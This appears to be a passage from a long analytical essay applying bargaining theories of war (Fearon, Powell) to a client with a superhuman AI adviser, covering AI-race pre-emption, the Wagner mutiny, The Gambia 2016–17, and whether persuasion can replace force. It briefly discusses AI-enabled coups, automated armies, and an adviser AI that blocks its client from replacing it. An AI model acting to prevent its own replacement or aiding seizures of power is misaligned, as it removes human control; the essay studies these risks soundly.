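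An adviser with a perfect record may still be disbelieved when the stakes are unusually high. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel showed that an enemy may tell the truth for a long time to gain someone's trust, then deceive him when it matters most. A general who believed everything the president's adviser said about fuel prices and border clashes could still doubt the adviser's promise that he would be safe if he surrendered.

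## Promises that cannot be believed

That general doubts whether the president is telling the truth. Even if he could read her mind and saw that she meant every word of her offer, he might still refuse it, because by next year she could be strong enough to break her promise, and by then she might want to.

The political scientist James Fearon treats these as separate causes of war. His *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the point that war is costly, so there should always be some peaceful way to divide whatever is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. Explaining a war between rational opponents therefore means explaining why they failed to agree on such a division.

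He finds two convincing reasons. The first is that one side may know something about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and have a motive to lie about it. The second is the commitment problem, which is why the general would refuse. He also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but doubts that they explain many wars, because one side can usually compensate the other with something else.

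### A war that foresight prevents

Suppose a client and a rival dispute 100 units of power. The client would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost her 10, so war is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to her. The rival knows whether fighting would cost it 5 or 25, but she considers the two equally likely. Its *reservation value*, the least it will accept rather than fight, depends on which it is:

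- **Low cost:** 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35
- **High cost:** 0.4 × 100 − 25 = 15

A peaceful deal exists in both cases, since she needs only 50 and the rival needs at most 35. But suppose she can make just one demand. If she demands 65, she leaves 35, and either kind of rival accepts. If she demands 85, a high-cost rival accepts and a low-cost rival fights, so she can expect:

0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 50 = 67.5

That is more than 65, so she demands 85 and gets a war half the time. She would choose the safe demand only if she thought the rival was more than about 57% likely to have the low cost.

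If a perfect adviser tells her which rival she faces, she demands 65 from the low-cost rival and 85 from the high-cost one. She gets 75 on average, and there is no war. An adviser that identifies the rival's cost correctly 60% of the time also helps. When it reports a low cost, the rival is likely enough to have one that she demands 65. When it reports a high cost, she demands 85, and war follows only if the report is wrong. The chance of war falls from 50% to 20%. An adviser that was right 55% of the time would change nothing, because she would demand 85 whatever it reported.

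If the rival told her that war would do it little harm, she could not rely on the claim, because a rival expecting great harm would say the same. Fearon gives an example from July 1914. Germany's foreign secretary wrote that there was sure to be "some blustering" from Russia if Austria moved against Serbia. Three days later, the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate such a move. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where leaders knew that Russia had reason to bluff.

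Russia and Japan went to war in 1904 after Russia misjudged Japan's strength. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side even odds if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have spoiled its plan by explaining how it meant to win. An adviser in St Petersburg that judged the Japanese army correctly might have persuaded the tsar to offer more over Korea and Manchuria. According to Fearon, most historians who have studied the case think Japan would have compromised.

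Some misjudgements come from poor reasoning rather than hidden facts. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders saw an opponent stand firm and lowered their estimate of their own chances in a war. An adviser could correct this error for its client, but the rival could still make it.

The client keeps everything that perfect foresight saves, and the rival gets only what it would have got by fighting, 35 or 15. If the client had previously played safe and demanded 65 from everyone, a high-cost rival's share would fall from 35 to 15 when she acquired the adviser. Rivals therefore have good reason to stay hard to predict. Offering a rival no more than its reservation value also leaves no room for error. If the adviser estimates that value at 15 and it is really 17, there will be a war because the offer was 2 units too low. A sensible client would offer a little more than the adviser thought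 necessary.

### When learning more leads to war

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that hidden information explains some wars poorly. In a long civil war, each side usually has a good idea of the other's abilities and resolve after a few years, yet the fighting continues.

His other example is the lead-up to the Second World War. Britain and France were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made larger and larger concessions to find out. If uncertainty had been the only problem, learning what he wanted should have led them to offer enough. Instead, Britain became more willing to fight as it became more certain of his aims. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." An adviser that had understood Hitler's aims in 1936 might have made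 the war start sooner instead of preventing it.

### A war that both sides see coming

Now suppose the client and the rival dispute something worth 100 this year and another 300 over the years that follow. If they go to war, each side loses 10 and the winner takes everything from then on. The rival has a 50% chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance from next year on, and both sides know all of this.

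If the rival fights now, it can expect:

0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190

If the rival waits, the client can give it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year a war would be worth only 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20 to the rival, so the client would need to leave it only 20. Waiting is therefore worth at most 120 to the rival, while war now is worth 190, so it fights. War now is also worth 190 to the client, so both would have done better with an even split of the 400, which would have given each of them 200.

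She would promise the rival 100 of next year's 300, but next year she could cut that to 20, and the rival would do no better by fighting. Powell allows for a more generous client, but even she could get 0.9 × 300 − 10 = 260 by fighting next year, so no one would believe a promise to settle for less. That leaves at most 40 for the rival, which makes waiting worth 140, still far short of 190.

Fearon points out that a declining state may fight to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, so the rival in this example could choose war even if it didn't fear an attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have had a strong incentive to push harder there. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would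 back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts, from one round to the next, by more than peace would save. In the example, the client could secure 190 by fighting this year and 260 by fighting next year, a shift of 70. War would waste only 20. A smaller decline would leave the rival willing to wait, if it received all of this year's 100:

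| Rival's chance of winning next year | Value of waiting | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 240 | waits |
| 40% | 210 | waits |
| 33% | about 190 | could do either |
| 30% | 180 | fights |
| 10% | 120 | fights |

At 30%, perfect foresight can cause a war that would not happen if the client knew less. The rival's reservation value next year would be 80. A client who didn't know the exact figure might leave the rival 95 to be safe. Waiting would then be worth 195 to the rival, so it would wait. If her adviser will know that the figure is 80, the rival expects to get only 80 and fights now. She could promise to ignore her adviser next year, but she would gain by breaking that promise too.

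The officer who doubted an amnesty from a leader who would soon be stronger had the same problem. So did the weaker members of the junta, who expected the strongest to turn on them. The president can't solve this problem by explaining her offer better, because they already understand the offer.

### The temptation to strike first

Fearon illustrates another commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than fight a fair duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace.

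Suppose two equally strong sides dispute 100, and war costs each of them 10. If attacking first raises a side's chance of winning to 55%, a surprise attack is worth 45, so both prefer an even split. If it raises the chance to 65%, a surprise attack is worth 55. Each side then needs at least 55 to hold back, but there is only 100 to share. Powell shows that this too is a shift in power, because a side that keeps negotiating gives the other a chance to attack first.

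Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first causes many wars by itself. European states had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks this advantage more often makes other problems worse, by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

A coup may come closer to the pure case, since a general who is asleep when the police arrive has little chance of resisting. If the president's adviser can tell her where he will be on Tuesday night and which officers would carry out an arrest, a surprise move by her is more likely to succeed. Generals who know this may feel that another week of negotiating is too dangerous, even if she has no plan to arrest anyone.

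### Attacking an AI leader

A state with rapidly improving AI may make its rivals the declining side. They might have a fair chance of stopping it this year and almost none later. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two mechanisms here and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly from commitment problems.

In the influential proposal *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would act to stop a rival from building *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They would have reason to stop the project before it succeeded, because the rival might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and possibly gain enough power to dictate terms to everyone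 else.

Rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling the training of a new model. If that failed, they could attack power and cooling systems with cyberweapons, and eventually bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think a leader would find it very hard to protect itself. Missiles can reach data centres above ground, while building them underground could take three to five times as long and would not keep out spies. States that understand this should give up bidding for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

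Governments have considered such attacks before. In the early 1960s the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme. It didn't attack, so this is also evidence that a worried state may decide to live with a rival's new weapon.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had made a similar warning the basis of an argument against racing. People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that other states know it. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would then risk war. They see only three ways to avoid that risk:

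- Rivals don't understand what is at stake. But then they aren't racing, and there is no need to race against them.
- The leader hides its progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres.
- Rivals expect to win the race themselves. It must then be very close, which leaves no time to make the technology safe.

Rivals may erase the leader's lead by stealing its research, but if they can't steal it, they have more reason to attack.

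They argue that states can escape because the situation is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to show restraint as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would race whatever the other did. They add that mutual restraint is so much better than a race that even very imperfect verification could be enough.

That last claim depends on how bad it is to be the only one who holds back. Suppose each side gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 2 if it races alone. If holding back alone gets it 0, a state should hold back when it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do so. If holding back alone gets it −100, it needs to be about 93% sure. Katzke and Futerman assume that states see being at an enemy's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes, so the higher figure seems closer to their account. They argue more convincingly that a state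 could be fairly sure of the other's restraint, because such a large project would be hard to hide.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is less sure that rivals would act. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he breaks the argument into three steps, using the case of China trying to stop an American project. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay the project by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

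He lists several reasons why China might not attack. Its nuclear weapons might still deter an opponent with superintelligence. It might expect to catch up by stealing the finished models. It would also have to fear American retaliation, especially for an attack on American soil. And there may be no obvious moment to act, because the leader can expand its project in steps that each look too small to justify an attack.

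Small steps may also make a peaceful deal easier. By Powell's condition, if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, patient states can tolerate a fall of up to 25 percentage points in their chance of winning between rounds of bargaining. A fall of 40 points would lead to war if it came all at once, but not necessarily if it came in four steps with a new deal after each. The outcome therefore depends on how fast AI advances compared with diplomacy. If a lead becomes decisive in the time it takes to arrange a summit, states will have no later round in which to adjust the terms.

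A very good adviser could make the danger worse. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that no one can be confident of winning an AI arms race until late in the race, if at all, and that this uncertainty gives everyone a reason to seek safer alternatives. It adds that if one power did become confident, an adversary might see an existential threat that called for a pre-emptive strike. Accurate forecasts on both sides would remove some of the doubt that keeps them cautious, by showing the leader that it was going to win and its rivals how little time they had.

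Even a standoff that works may not last. Powell describes a different route to war, in which a state compares the cost of holding off a threat year after year with the cost of trying to end it. Spying on every large data centre and staying ready to sabotage them would be expensive, and some government might eventually decide that one decisive attack was cheaper. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use the standoff to agree on ways of checking one another's projects, and don't mean it to last for decades.

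### The Wagner mutiny, 2023

In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Russian mercenary company Wagner, was about to lose his independence. The defence ministry had ordered irregular units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, and he refused. He still had thousands of experienced fighters with tanks and air defences, but he might not keep them for long.

On 24 June his men took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost without resistance, and a column set off for Moscow. On the way, Wagner shot down several Russian aircraft and killed their crews. Prigozhin later said that he had marched to prevent Wagner's destruction, not to overthrow the government. This account fits the declining rival in the example quite well, though he also had a long feud with the defence minister and may have hoped that army officers would join him.

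American officials reportedly noticed preparations for the mutiny days before it began, and the head of Russia's National Guard said afterwards that word of the plan had leaked, but the mutiny still went ahead.

President Vladimir Putin called the mutiny treason that morning and promised to punish those responsible. By evening President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had helped arrange a deal. Prigozhin would turn back and move to Belarus, and Russia would drop the charges against him and not punish his men. When reporters asked what guaranteed that Prigozhin could leave safely, the Kremlin's spokesman cited Putin's word.

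The deal prevented a battle outside Moscow. Over the following weeks Wagner handed over its heavy weapons, more than 2,000 pieces of equipment by the defence ministry's count. On 23 August, two months after the mutiny began, Prigozhin's plane crashed north-west of Moscow, killing all ten people aboard, including Prigozhin and Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin. Western officials suspected an assassination. The Kremlin denied it, and Putin later suggested that hand grenades had exploded on board.

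If Putin ordered Prigozhin's death, the deal failed in the way the bargaining model predicts. Prigozhin had the most leverage while his column was on the road to Moscow, and he lost most of it when the column turned round. He may have accepted the deal because fighting on looked worse. Few officers had joined him, and several thousand men could hardly have held the capital. Someone who expects to lose may reasonably accept a promise he only half believes. But Prigozhin kept travelling in Russia afterwards, so he may have trusted the promise too much.

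Lukashenko could carry messages and offer Prigozhin somewhere to live, but he relied on Russian support and couldn't make Putin keep his word. The next rebel commander to receive such an offer will probably assume the crash that killed Prigozhin was deliberate, even if it was an accident.

### Inspectors and guarantors

In the example with the shrinking rival, waiting is worth 120 and fighting is worth 190, so a remedy has to make waiting worth at least 70 more. Verification can't do this by itself, because both sides already know everything. It helps only if the rival learns of a broken promise while it is still strong enough to respond. Suppose a state that broke a limit on AI training would need six months to gain a decisive lead. If inspectors caught the violation after one month, other states would have five months to act, but if inspectors took six months, it would be too late.

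Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal secrets that an enemy could use. Arms control works best when the forbidden technology is easy for inspectors to distinguish from civilian technology and is not used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, while AI in general meets neither.

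That is a problem for rivals who fear the president's adviser, because from outside, a data centre working out how to isolate the generals looks just like one answering customers' questions.

AI could help design better inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a facility's code and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model. *Coercive Cooperation* argues that advanced AI could design both the inspections and defences strong enough to make attack pointless. It describes technical feasibility as the easier part, and argues that the main obstacles are that governments don't realise such an arrangement is possible, their institutions resist change, and they don't trust one another.

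The essay's illustrative payoffs suggest that trust would still need some enforcement. Cooperation is worth 95 to each side, and successful domination is worth 100 to the winner and −100 to the loser. A state could therefore gain 5 by cheating a cooperative rival. If getting caught means an arms race that is worth 0 on average, even a 5% chance of getting caught removes that gain. But this deterrent works only if the victim can still race when it discovers the cheating.

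An outside guarantor could supply the missing enforcement. Suppose the client promises the shrinking rival all of this year's 100 and 100 of the later 300, so that each side gets 200. If the guarantor will enforce the second payment with probability g, and the client will otherwise cut it to 20, waiting is worth:

100 + 100g + 20(1 − g)

This reaches 190 only when g is 87.5%. A guarantor who will probably help isn't good enough, even though the deal would be better than war for both sides.

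Guarantees seem to matter most when one side has to disarm. The political scientist Barbara Walter found in 1997 that only 20% of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended at the bargaining table, compared with 55% of wars between states. She argued that rebels who give up their weapons can no longer protect themselves if the government breaks the deal, so they need an outside power to protect them. Ukraine received a much weaker promise in 1994, when it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons left on its territory. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but none agreed to fight for it, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

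The president's adviser could find the state that the generals trust most and draft terms for it to guarantee, but it couldn't give that state an army or a reason to use one. The more dominant the president is, the fewer guarantors could stop her. Delaney has trouble imagining anything the United States could say beforehand that would bind it after it gained a decisive advantage, since ordinary international pressure would no longer work.

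### Giving up some of the advantage

She could instead limit how far her rivals decline. If a declining rival still had a one-in-three chance of winning next year, it could get 90 then without relying on her goodwill. If she also gave it all of this year's 100, waiting would be worth 190 to it, as much as fighting. She would get nothing this year but 210 later, more than the 190 she would get from war. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength, and that European powers did something similar when a state that had won territory let the others make compensating gains.

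For the president, this might mean leaving the generals in command of part of the capital's garrison. That would protect them better than a written amnesty, because they could resist if she broke her word. But it would also reduce her dominance and give them a better chance in any later coup.

Sharing AI could work in a similar way if the AI is the source of her advantage. If the generals use her system through an account, she can close the account when they most need it. A copy on their own computers would be a more lasting concession, but even that might not make them equal. Delaney points out that a state with fewer chips may be unable to compete using the same models. The generals could also use their copy to plan a coup, and sharing powerful models widely could give terrorists access to them.

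Another option is to give the rival part of the future gains now. In the example, the client would have to give the rival an asset worth about 78 of the later 300, on top of this year's 100, and be unable to take it back. Her adviser could calculate that figure and suggest which asset to give. For a general, the asset might be money in a foreign bank, although he would then depend on the bank and its government to protect it.

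Some assets make the recipient stronger, so the recipient may be unable to promise credibly that it won't use them to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell's analysis suggests dividing such a transfer into small pieces, none of which changes the balance of power much by itself. An adviser might be good at finding those pieces, but a mountain pass or the command of a garrison may be impossible to divide.

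Delaney mentions one way the AI itself might enforce a promise. The United States could write rules for its AI that forbid it to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build a replacement without that ban. He thinks the United States may be unwilling to bind itself so strictly.

The president could try something similar with an adviser that refuses to help her break the amnesty. If her growing strength comes mainly from the adviser, its refusal would limit the strength the generals fear. They would have to check that it would refuse, and that she couldn't retrain it or buy another. If it also stopped her from replacing it, it would be using power against its own client and would no longer be only an adviser. She might also be unable to change the rule if it turned out to be a mistake.

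## Whether peaceful success depends on force held in reserve

Most ways of making a promise believable rely on someone being able to use force. An outside guarantor needs an army, and generals who keep part of the capital's garrison can fight if the president breaks her word. The fifth premise doesn't allow the client such backing, so it matters exactly what force she has.

A client *holds* force if armed people take her orders. She can *borrow* it if someone else, such as a court or an allied government, might send armed people to help her. Force is *absent* if she neither holds it nor can borrow it. The president in the running example commands no troops, but police guard her and the courts support her. She therefore holds a little force and could probably borrow more.

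The earlier cases fall roughly into these groups:

| Case | Client | Force behind the client |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1940–41 | Britain | Held |
| Algiers, 1961 | President de Gaulle | Held, though some units had rebelled |
| Spain, 1981 | King Juan Carlos | Held, if the regional commanders obeyed him |
| Turkey, 2016 | President Erdoğan | Held, though some units had rebelled |
| Ukraine, 2022 | The United States | Held, but Washington wasn't going to use it |
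| Brazil, 2022 | The winner of the election | Absent until he took office, unless he could borrow it |
| South Korea, 2024 | Opposition lawmakers | Absent, unless they could borrow it |
| Nigeria, 2025 | President Tinubu | Held |

Brazil and South Korea are the closest examples of a client without force. Both crises were short and the law favored the unarmed side, so neither is evidence that a client could stay dominant for years without force.

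### The Gambia, 2016–17

Yahya Jammeh had ruled The Gambia, a small country almost surrounded by Senegal, since leading a coup in 1994. On 1 December 2016 he lost a presidential election to Adama Barrow, with 40% of the vote to Barrow's 43%. He conceded on television the next day but rejected the result a week later. Jammeh controlled the army and a well-equipped presidential guard, while Barrow had no troops.

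*Back from the Brink* (Brubaker and Druet, 2020) describes what followed, using interviews and internal UN records. On 13 December, Liberia's president led West African heads of state to Banjul, the Gambian capital, to persuade Jammeh to leave, but he refused. The regional bloc, ECOWAS, then formed a mediation team and prepared standby forces, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2017). On 17 December, ECOWAS promised to take "all necessary measures" to enforce the election result.

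A second group of leaders came on 13 January. The King of Morocco offered Jammeh temporary refuge and safe passage at about the same time, but Jammeh still refused to go.

Jammeh's support collapsed within days. His vice president and several ministers resigned, and the chief justice declined to hear his request to block Barrow's inauguration. Jammeh declared a state of emergency, and parliament voted to extend his term by 90 days, but the resignations spread to senior military figures.

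On 19 January Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal and asked ECOWAS for help. ECOWAS troops crossed the border into The Gambia, and Nigerian jets flew over Jammeh's official residence. The Gambian chief of defence said his men would welcome the ECOWAS soldiers.

Sources disagree about the size of the force. Brubaker and Druet count just over 2,500 troops on the border, while Global Observatory's *A New African Model of Coercion* (2017) says about 7,000 entered. Either way, the force far outnumbered the Gambian army, which had at most about 1,000 soldiers, some 350 of them abroad on UN missions.

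The presidents of Guinea and Mauritania and the UN envoy, Mohamed Ibn Chambas, were still talking to Jammeh. They offered a joint declaration that he had preserved the peace and that no one would seize his lawfully acquired property. Then someone telephoned to offer him long-term exile in Equatorial Guinea. Brubaker and Druet report that this offer finally persuaded him to leave, which he did on 21 January.

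### What mediation might have achieved alone

Jammeh turned down a refuge on about 13 January and accepted one eight days later. This is the best evidence in this case that the opposing troops mattered, but the comparison is far from clean because other things had changed too. The later offer was for long-term exile rather than a temporary stay, his legal term had ended, and his own army had declined to fight. Some of his officers may have declined because they could see the opposing troops coming.

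The threat alone wasn't enough either. ECOWAS had threatened force for a month, and Jammeh let the final deadline pass even after two extensions. Global Observatory judges that a deal was not certain until the troops had entered. *#The Gambia Has Decided* (Tchie, Llorens Zabala and Chacha, 2025) calls the intervention decisive, while *Intervention in The Gambia may prove unique* (2017) also gives some credit to last-minute diplomacy and reported guarantees of money and safety.

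Jammeh was under threat of outside force during almost all of the mediation. The African Union had spoken of "all necessary measures" on 12 December, a day before the first group of presidents arrived. Brubaker and Druet's other case is more useful for studying mediation without such a threat.

In August 2016 Gabon's government announced that President Ali Bongo had beaten Jean Ping by 49.8% to 48.2%. Bongo officially won 95% of the vote in his stronghold, on a reported turnout of 99%. Riots broke out, and security forces stormed Ping's headquarters. The UN envoy, Abdoulaye Bathily, helped secure the release of detained opposition figures and persuaded Ping to appeal for calm and take his complaint to the constitutional court. No neighbouring state threatened to intervene. The court upheld Bongo's victory and he stayed in office. Brubaker and Druet think the UN's work prevented further deaths,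 but that the government would probably have kept power without it.

Mediation seems to have reduced violence in both countries, but in each the man with the stronger force behind him ended up as president. Two cases can't establish a rule, particularly since Bongo had many more foreign allies than Jammeh. Still, with mediation alone, Jammeh would most likely have stayed in power in The Gambia, perhaps with less bloodshed than people feared.

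A superhuman adviser might have found an offer that Jammeh would have accepted in December. But he still had an army then, and his opponents accused him of torture and forced disappearances, so he would have needed a very good reason to give up the protection of office.

Persuasion did help Barrow get military backing from ECOWAS. Chambas persuaded the opposition to avoid protests that could have given Jammeh an excuse for a crackdown, and he urged ECOWAS leaders to wait for the UN Security Council's support. According to the Better Evidence Project, the European Union provided initial funds for the operation. An adviser could be very useful in assembling such a coalition. But Jammeh had made the task unusually easy by alienating his neighbours and by conceding defeat on television before he changed his mind. According to Global Observatory, similar conditions are unlikely to recur elsewhere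 in Africa.

A mostly Senegalese contingent stayed afterwards to protect the new government. Brubaker and Druet say its presence made reforming the Gambian army less urgent for Barrow and caused resentment. The troops did not enforce Barrow's promise to his coalition partners to serve only three years. He stayed for the full five and won re-election in 2021. allAfrica's *Discontent Runs High* (2026) reports that he was seeking a third term in December 2026.

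### The case that persuasion is enough

The Gambian army's refusal to fight supports an old argument that force depends on persuasion. In "Of the First Principles of Government", the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that rulers have only opinion to support them, because the people they govern are always stronger. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his soldiers "like men, by their opinion".

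Hume's notion of opinion includes beliefs about the government as well as affection for the ruler. One kind is *opinion of interest*, the belief that people benefit from the government and could not easily get a better one. Another is *opinion of right*, which includes the belief that the ruler is entitled to rule. A government is very secure if the people with weapons hold such opinions. Hume thought that fear of a tyrant also depends on opinion, because a tyrant can do little by his own strength. Anyone who fears him is afraid of the other people who obey him.

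In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) distinguishes power from violence more sharply. *Power* comes from people acting together and lasts only while they support it. *Violence* relies on weapons and can, up to a point, work without many people. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, she argues, but this superiority disappears once soldiers and police stop obeying, as in the Hungarian Revolution, when weapons changed hands within hours.

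One of Arendt's examples is de Gaulle. Conscripts in Algeria had followed his orders in 1961, but during the unrest of May 1968 he left Paris to see General Jacques Massu and other commanders. Arendt says he obtained their support through concessions, and that he would not have needed to go if commands had been enough.

If Hume and Arendt are right, the president seems able to do without force. The generals still need crews for their tanks, and an adviser better than anyone else at shaping the crews' beliefs could decide whose orders they obeyed.

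If the adviser succeeds, the crews might stay in barracks, in which case persuasion has worked without giving the president any force. But they might come over to her side and guard the palace. She would then hold force, and a general who gave up because of those guards would be giving up partly out of fear. Hume's sultan persuaded his soldiers so that he could use them against other people. Hume's argument is therefore much better support for the view that persuasion can produce force than for the view that a ruler can do without it.

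### How little violence it takes

Arendt wrote that violence "can always destroy power" but can never create it. She thought Gandhi's nonviolent campaign would have ended in massacre and submission if he had faced Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany instead of Britain. But Bernstein notes in *Violence* that Arendt saw Denmark's nonviolent resistance to the deportation of Jews as a rare success.

Generals who seized power by force would still need officials to collect taxes and soldiers to keep obeying. If they foresaw that nobody would cooperate, they might not attempt a coup. But if they went ahead anyway, they could kill the president before the lack of cooperation weakened them.

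She also has to keep people persuaded for years, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose that in any month there is a 99% chance that no armed group slips out of the adviser's influence and attacks, and that each month is independent. The chance of getting through ten years without an attack is:

0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 30%

If she has no force, the first attack removes her, so 30% is also her chance of staying in office. If she has guards who would defeat nine attacks in ten, her monthly chance of losing office falls to 0.1%, and her chance of lasting ten years rises to about 89%. Better persuasion could achieve the same result only by cutting the monthly risk of an attack to a tenth. Attacks would not really be independent, and an adviser might learn from each failed one, but that would help only a president whose guards had defeated the first attack.

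Even a small group that isn't won over can seize power. In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that a few battalions have been enough for some coups, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If a president won over all but three of an army's 60 battalions, those three could still take the capital if the other 57 were unwilling to fight fellow soldiers.

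Persuasion could still work under that condition, since what the 57 do depends largely on what they expect. But the president would then need some of them to be willing to use force for her, not just to refuse to join the coup.

### Armies without soldiers

Arendt thought no government could rest on violence alone, except one with robot soldiers, which could let one man with a button destroy anyone he pleased without anybody's support. The forecast she quoted, that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", proved badly wrong. Berkowitz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, connects her remark about robot soldiers to AI and to regimes that rely on violence instead of political support.

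Davidson and his co-authors likewise argue that even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate, and that AI systems could replace them all. Strikes and civil disobedience might then have little effect, and a ruler could eventually replace even the supporters who had helped him seize power. Davidson and his co-authors expect competition between states to encourage militaries to adopt such systems quickly, perhaps without adequate safeguards.

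If the generals controlled an automated army, the president's adviser would have no frightened conscripts to persuade. If she controlled it, she would no longer need to persuade soldiers, but she would hold enormous force. Her success in either case would not support the claim that persuasion is enough.

But someone still has to decide whom the machines obey. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect military AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and they think there will be pressure to make it follow the law. In one of their scenarios, a state trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first. Engineers, procurement officials and judges could all influence whom the robots obey, and the president's adviser could help her persuade them.

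Fewer people would have to cooperate, though. Suppose an unlawful order needs several people to carry it out, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. An order that needs 20 people would be carried out about 12% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. An order that needs three would be carried out about 73% of the time. This is one reason to support the co-authors' proposals that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

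The president would also have to start much earlier, because she can appeal to soldiers on the night of a coup but would need to reach the engineers before the robots entered service. A robot that put the law first might then protect her better than a doubtful conscript, since a court ruling could stop the robot, while the conscript would need the courage to disobey orders. But if the machines could maintain themselves and train their successors, she might eventually have only one person left to persuade, and that person would have no reason to listen to her.

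### Needing no force and never having to use it

The fifth premise requires that a client need no force, meaning that she would keep her position even if her rivals knew she had none. A client who keeps her position only because her rivals know she has force does not satisfy the premise, even if she goes ten years without using it.

A long peace is therefore weak evidence for the fifth premise, and it may even count against it. Suppose, as before, that an unarmed client with an excellent adviser has a 30% chance of a decade without an attack. Suppose also that a visible reserve of force would deter four attacks in five. The monthly risk then falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of a peaceful decade rises to about 79%. A historian who knew only that the decade had been peaceful, and had begun by thinking the two kinds of client equally common, should conclude that the client probably had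 force:

0.79 / (0.79 + 0.30) ≈ 72%

History can show fairly convincingly that some clients never have to use the force behind them. The Gambia comes close, since ECOWAS's troops crossed the border but did not have to fight a battle to make Jammeh leave. Showing that a client needs no force would take different cases, in which a visibly unarmed client lasted for years against rivals who had weapons and wanted to use them.

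Cases of peaceful success without force in reserve are hard to find, partly because those who lack force tend to lose before anyone would call them dominant. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has not had a successful coup since, but it kept a police force, and when rebels invaded from Nicaragua in 1955, it turned to the Organization of American States for help. Its experience suggests that having no generals can make a country safer from coups, but it doesn't show whether armed generals can be talked out of one.

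The lack of good historical examples doesn't prove that the fifth premise is false, because no past ruler had a superhuman adviser. Researchers could test part of the question in a strategy game like Freeciv by removing one player's army, telling the other players that it's gone, and replaying the same position with better and worse advisers. If the unarmed player kept surviving as the opponents improved, that would be some evidence for the premise, though players don't face the real consequences of losing power, such as prison.
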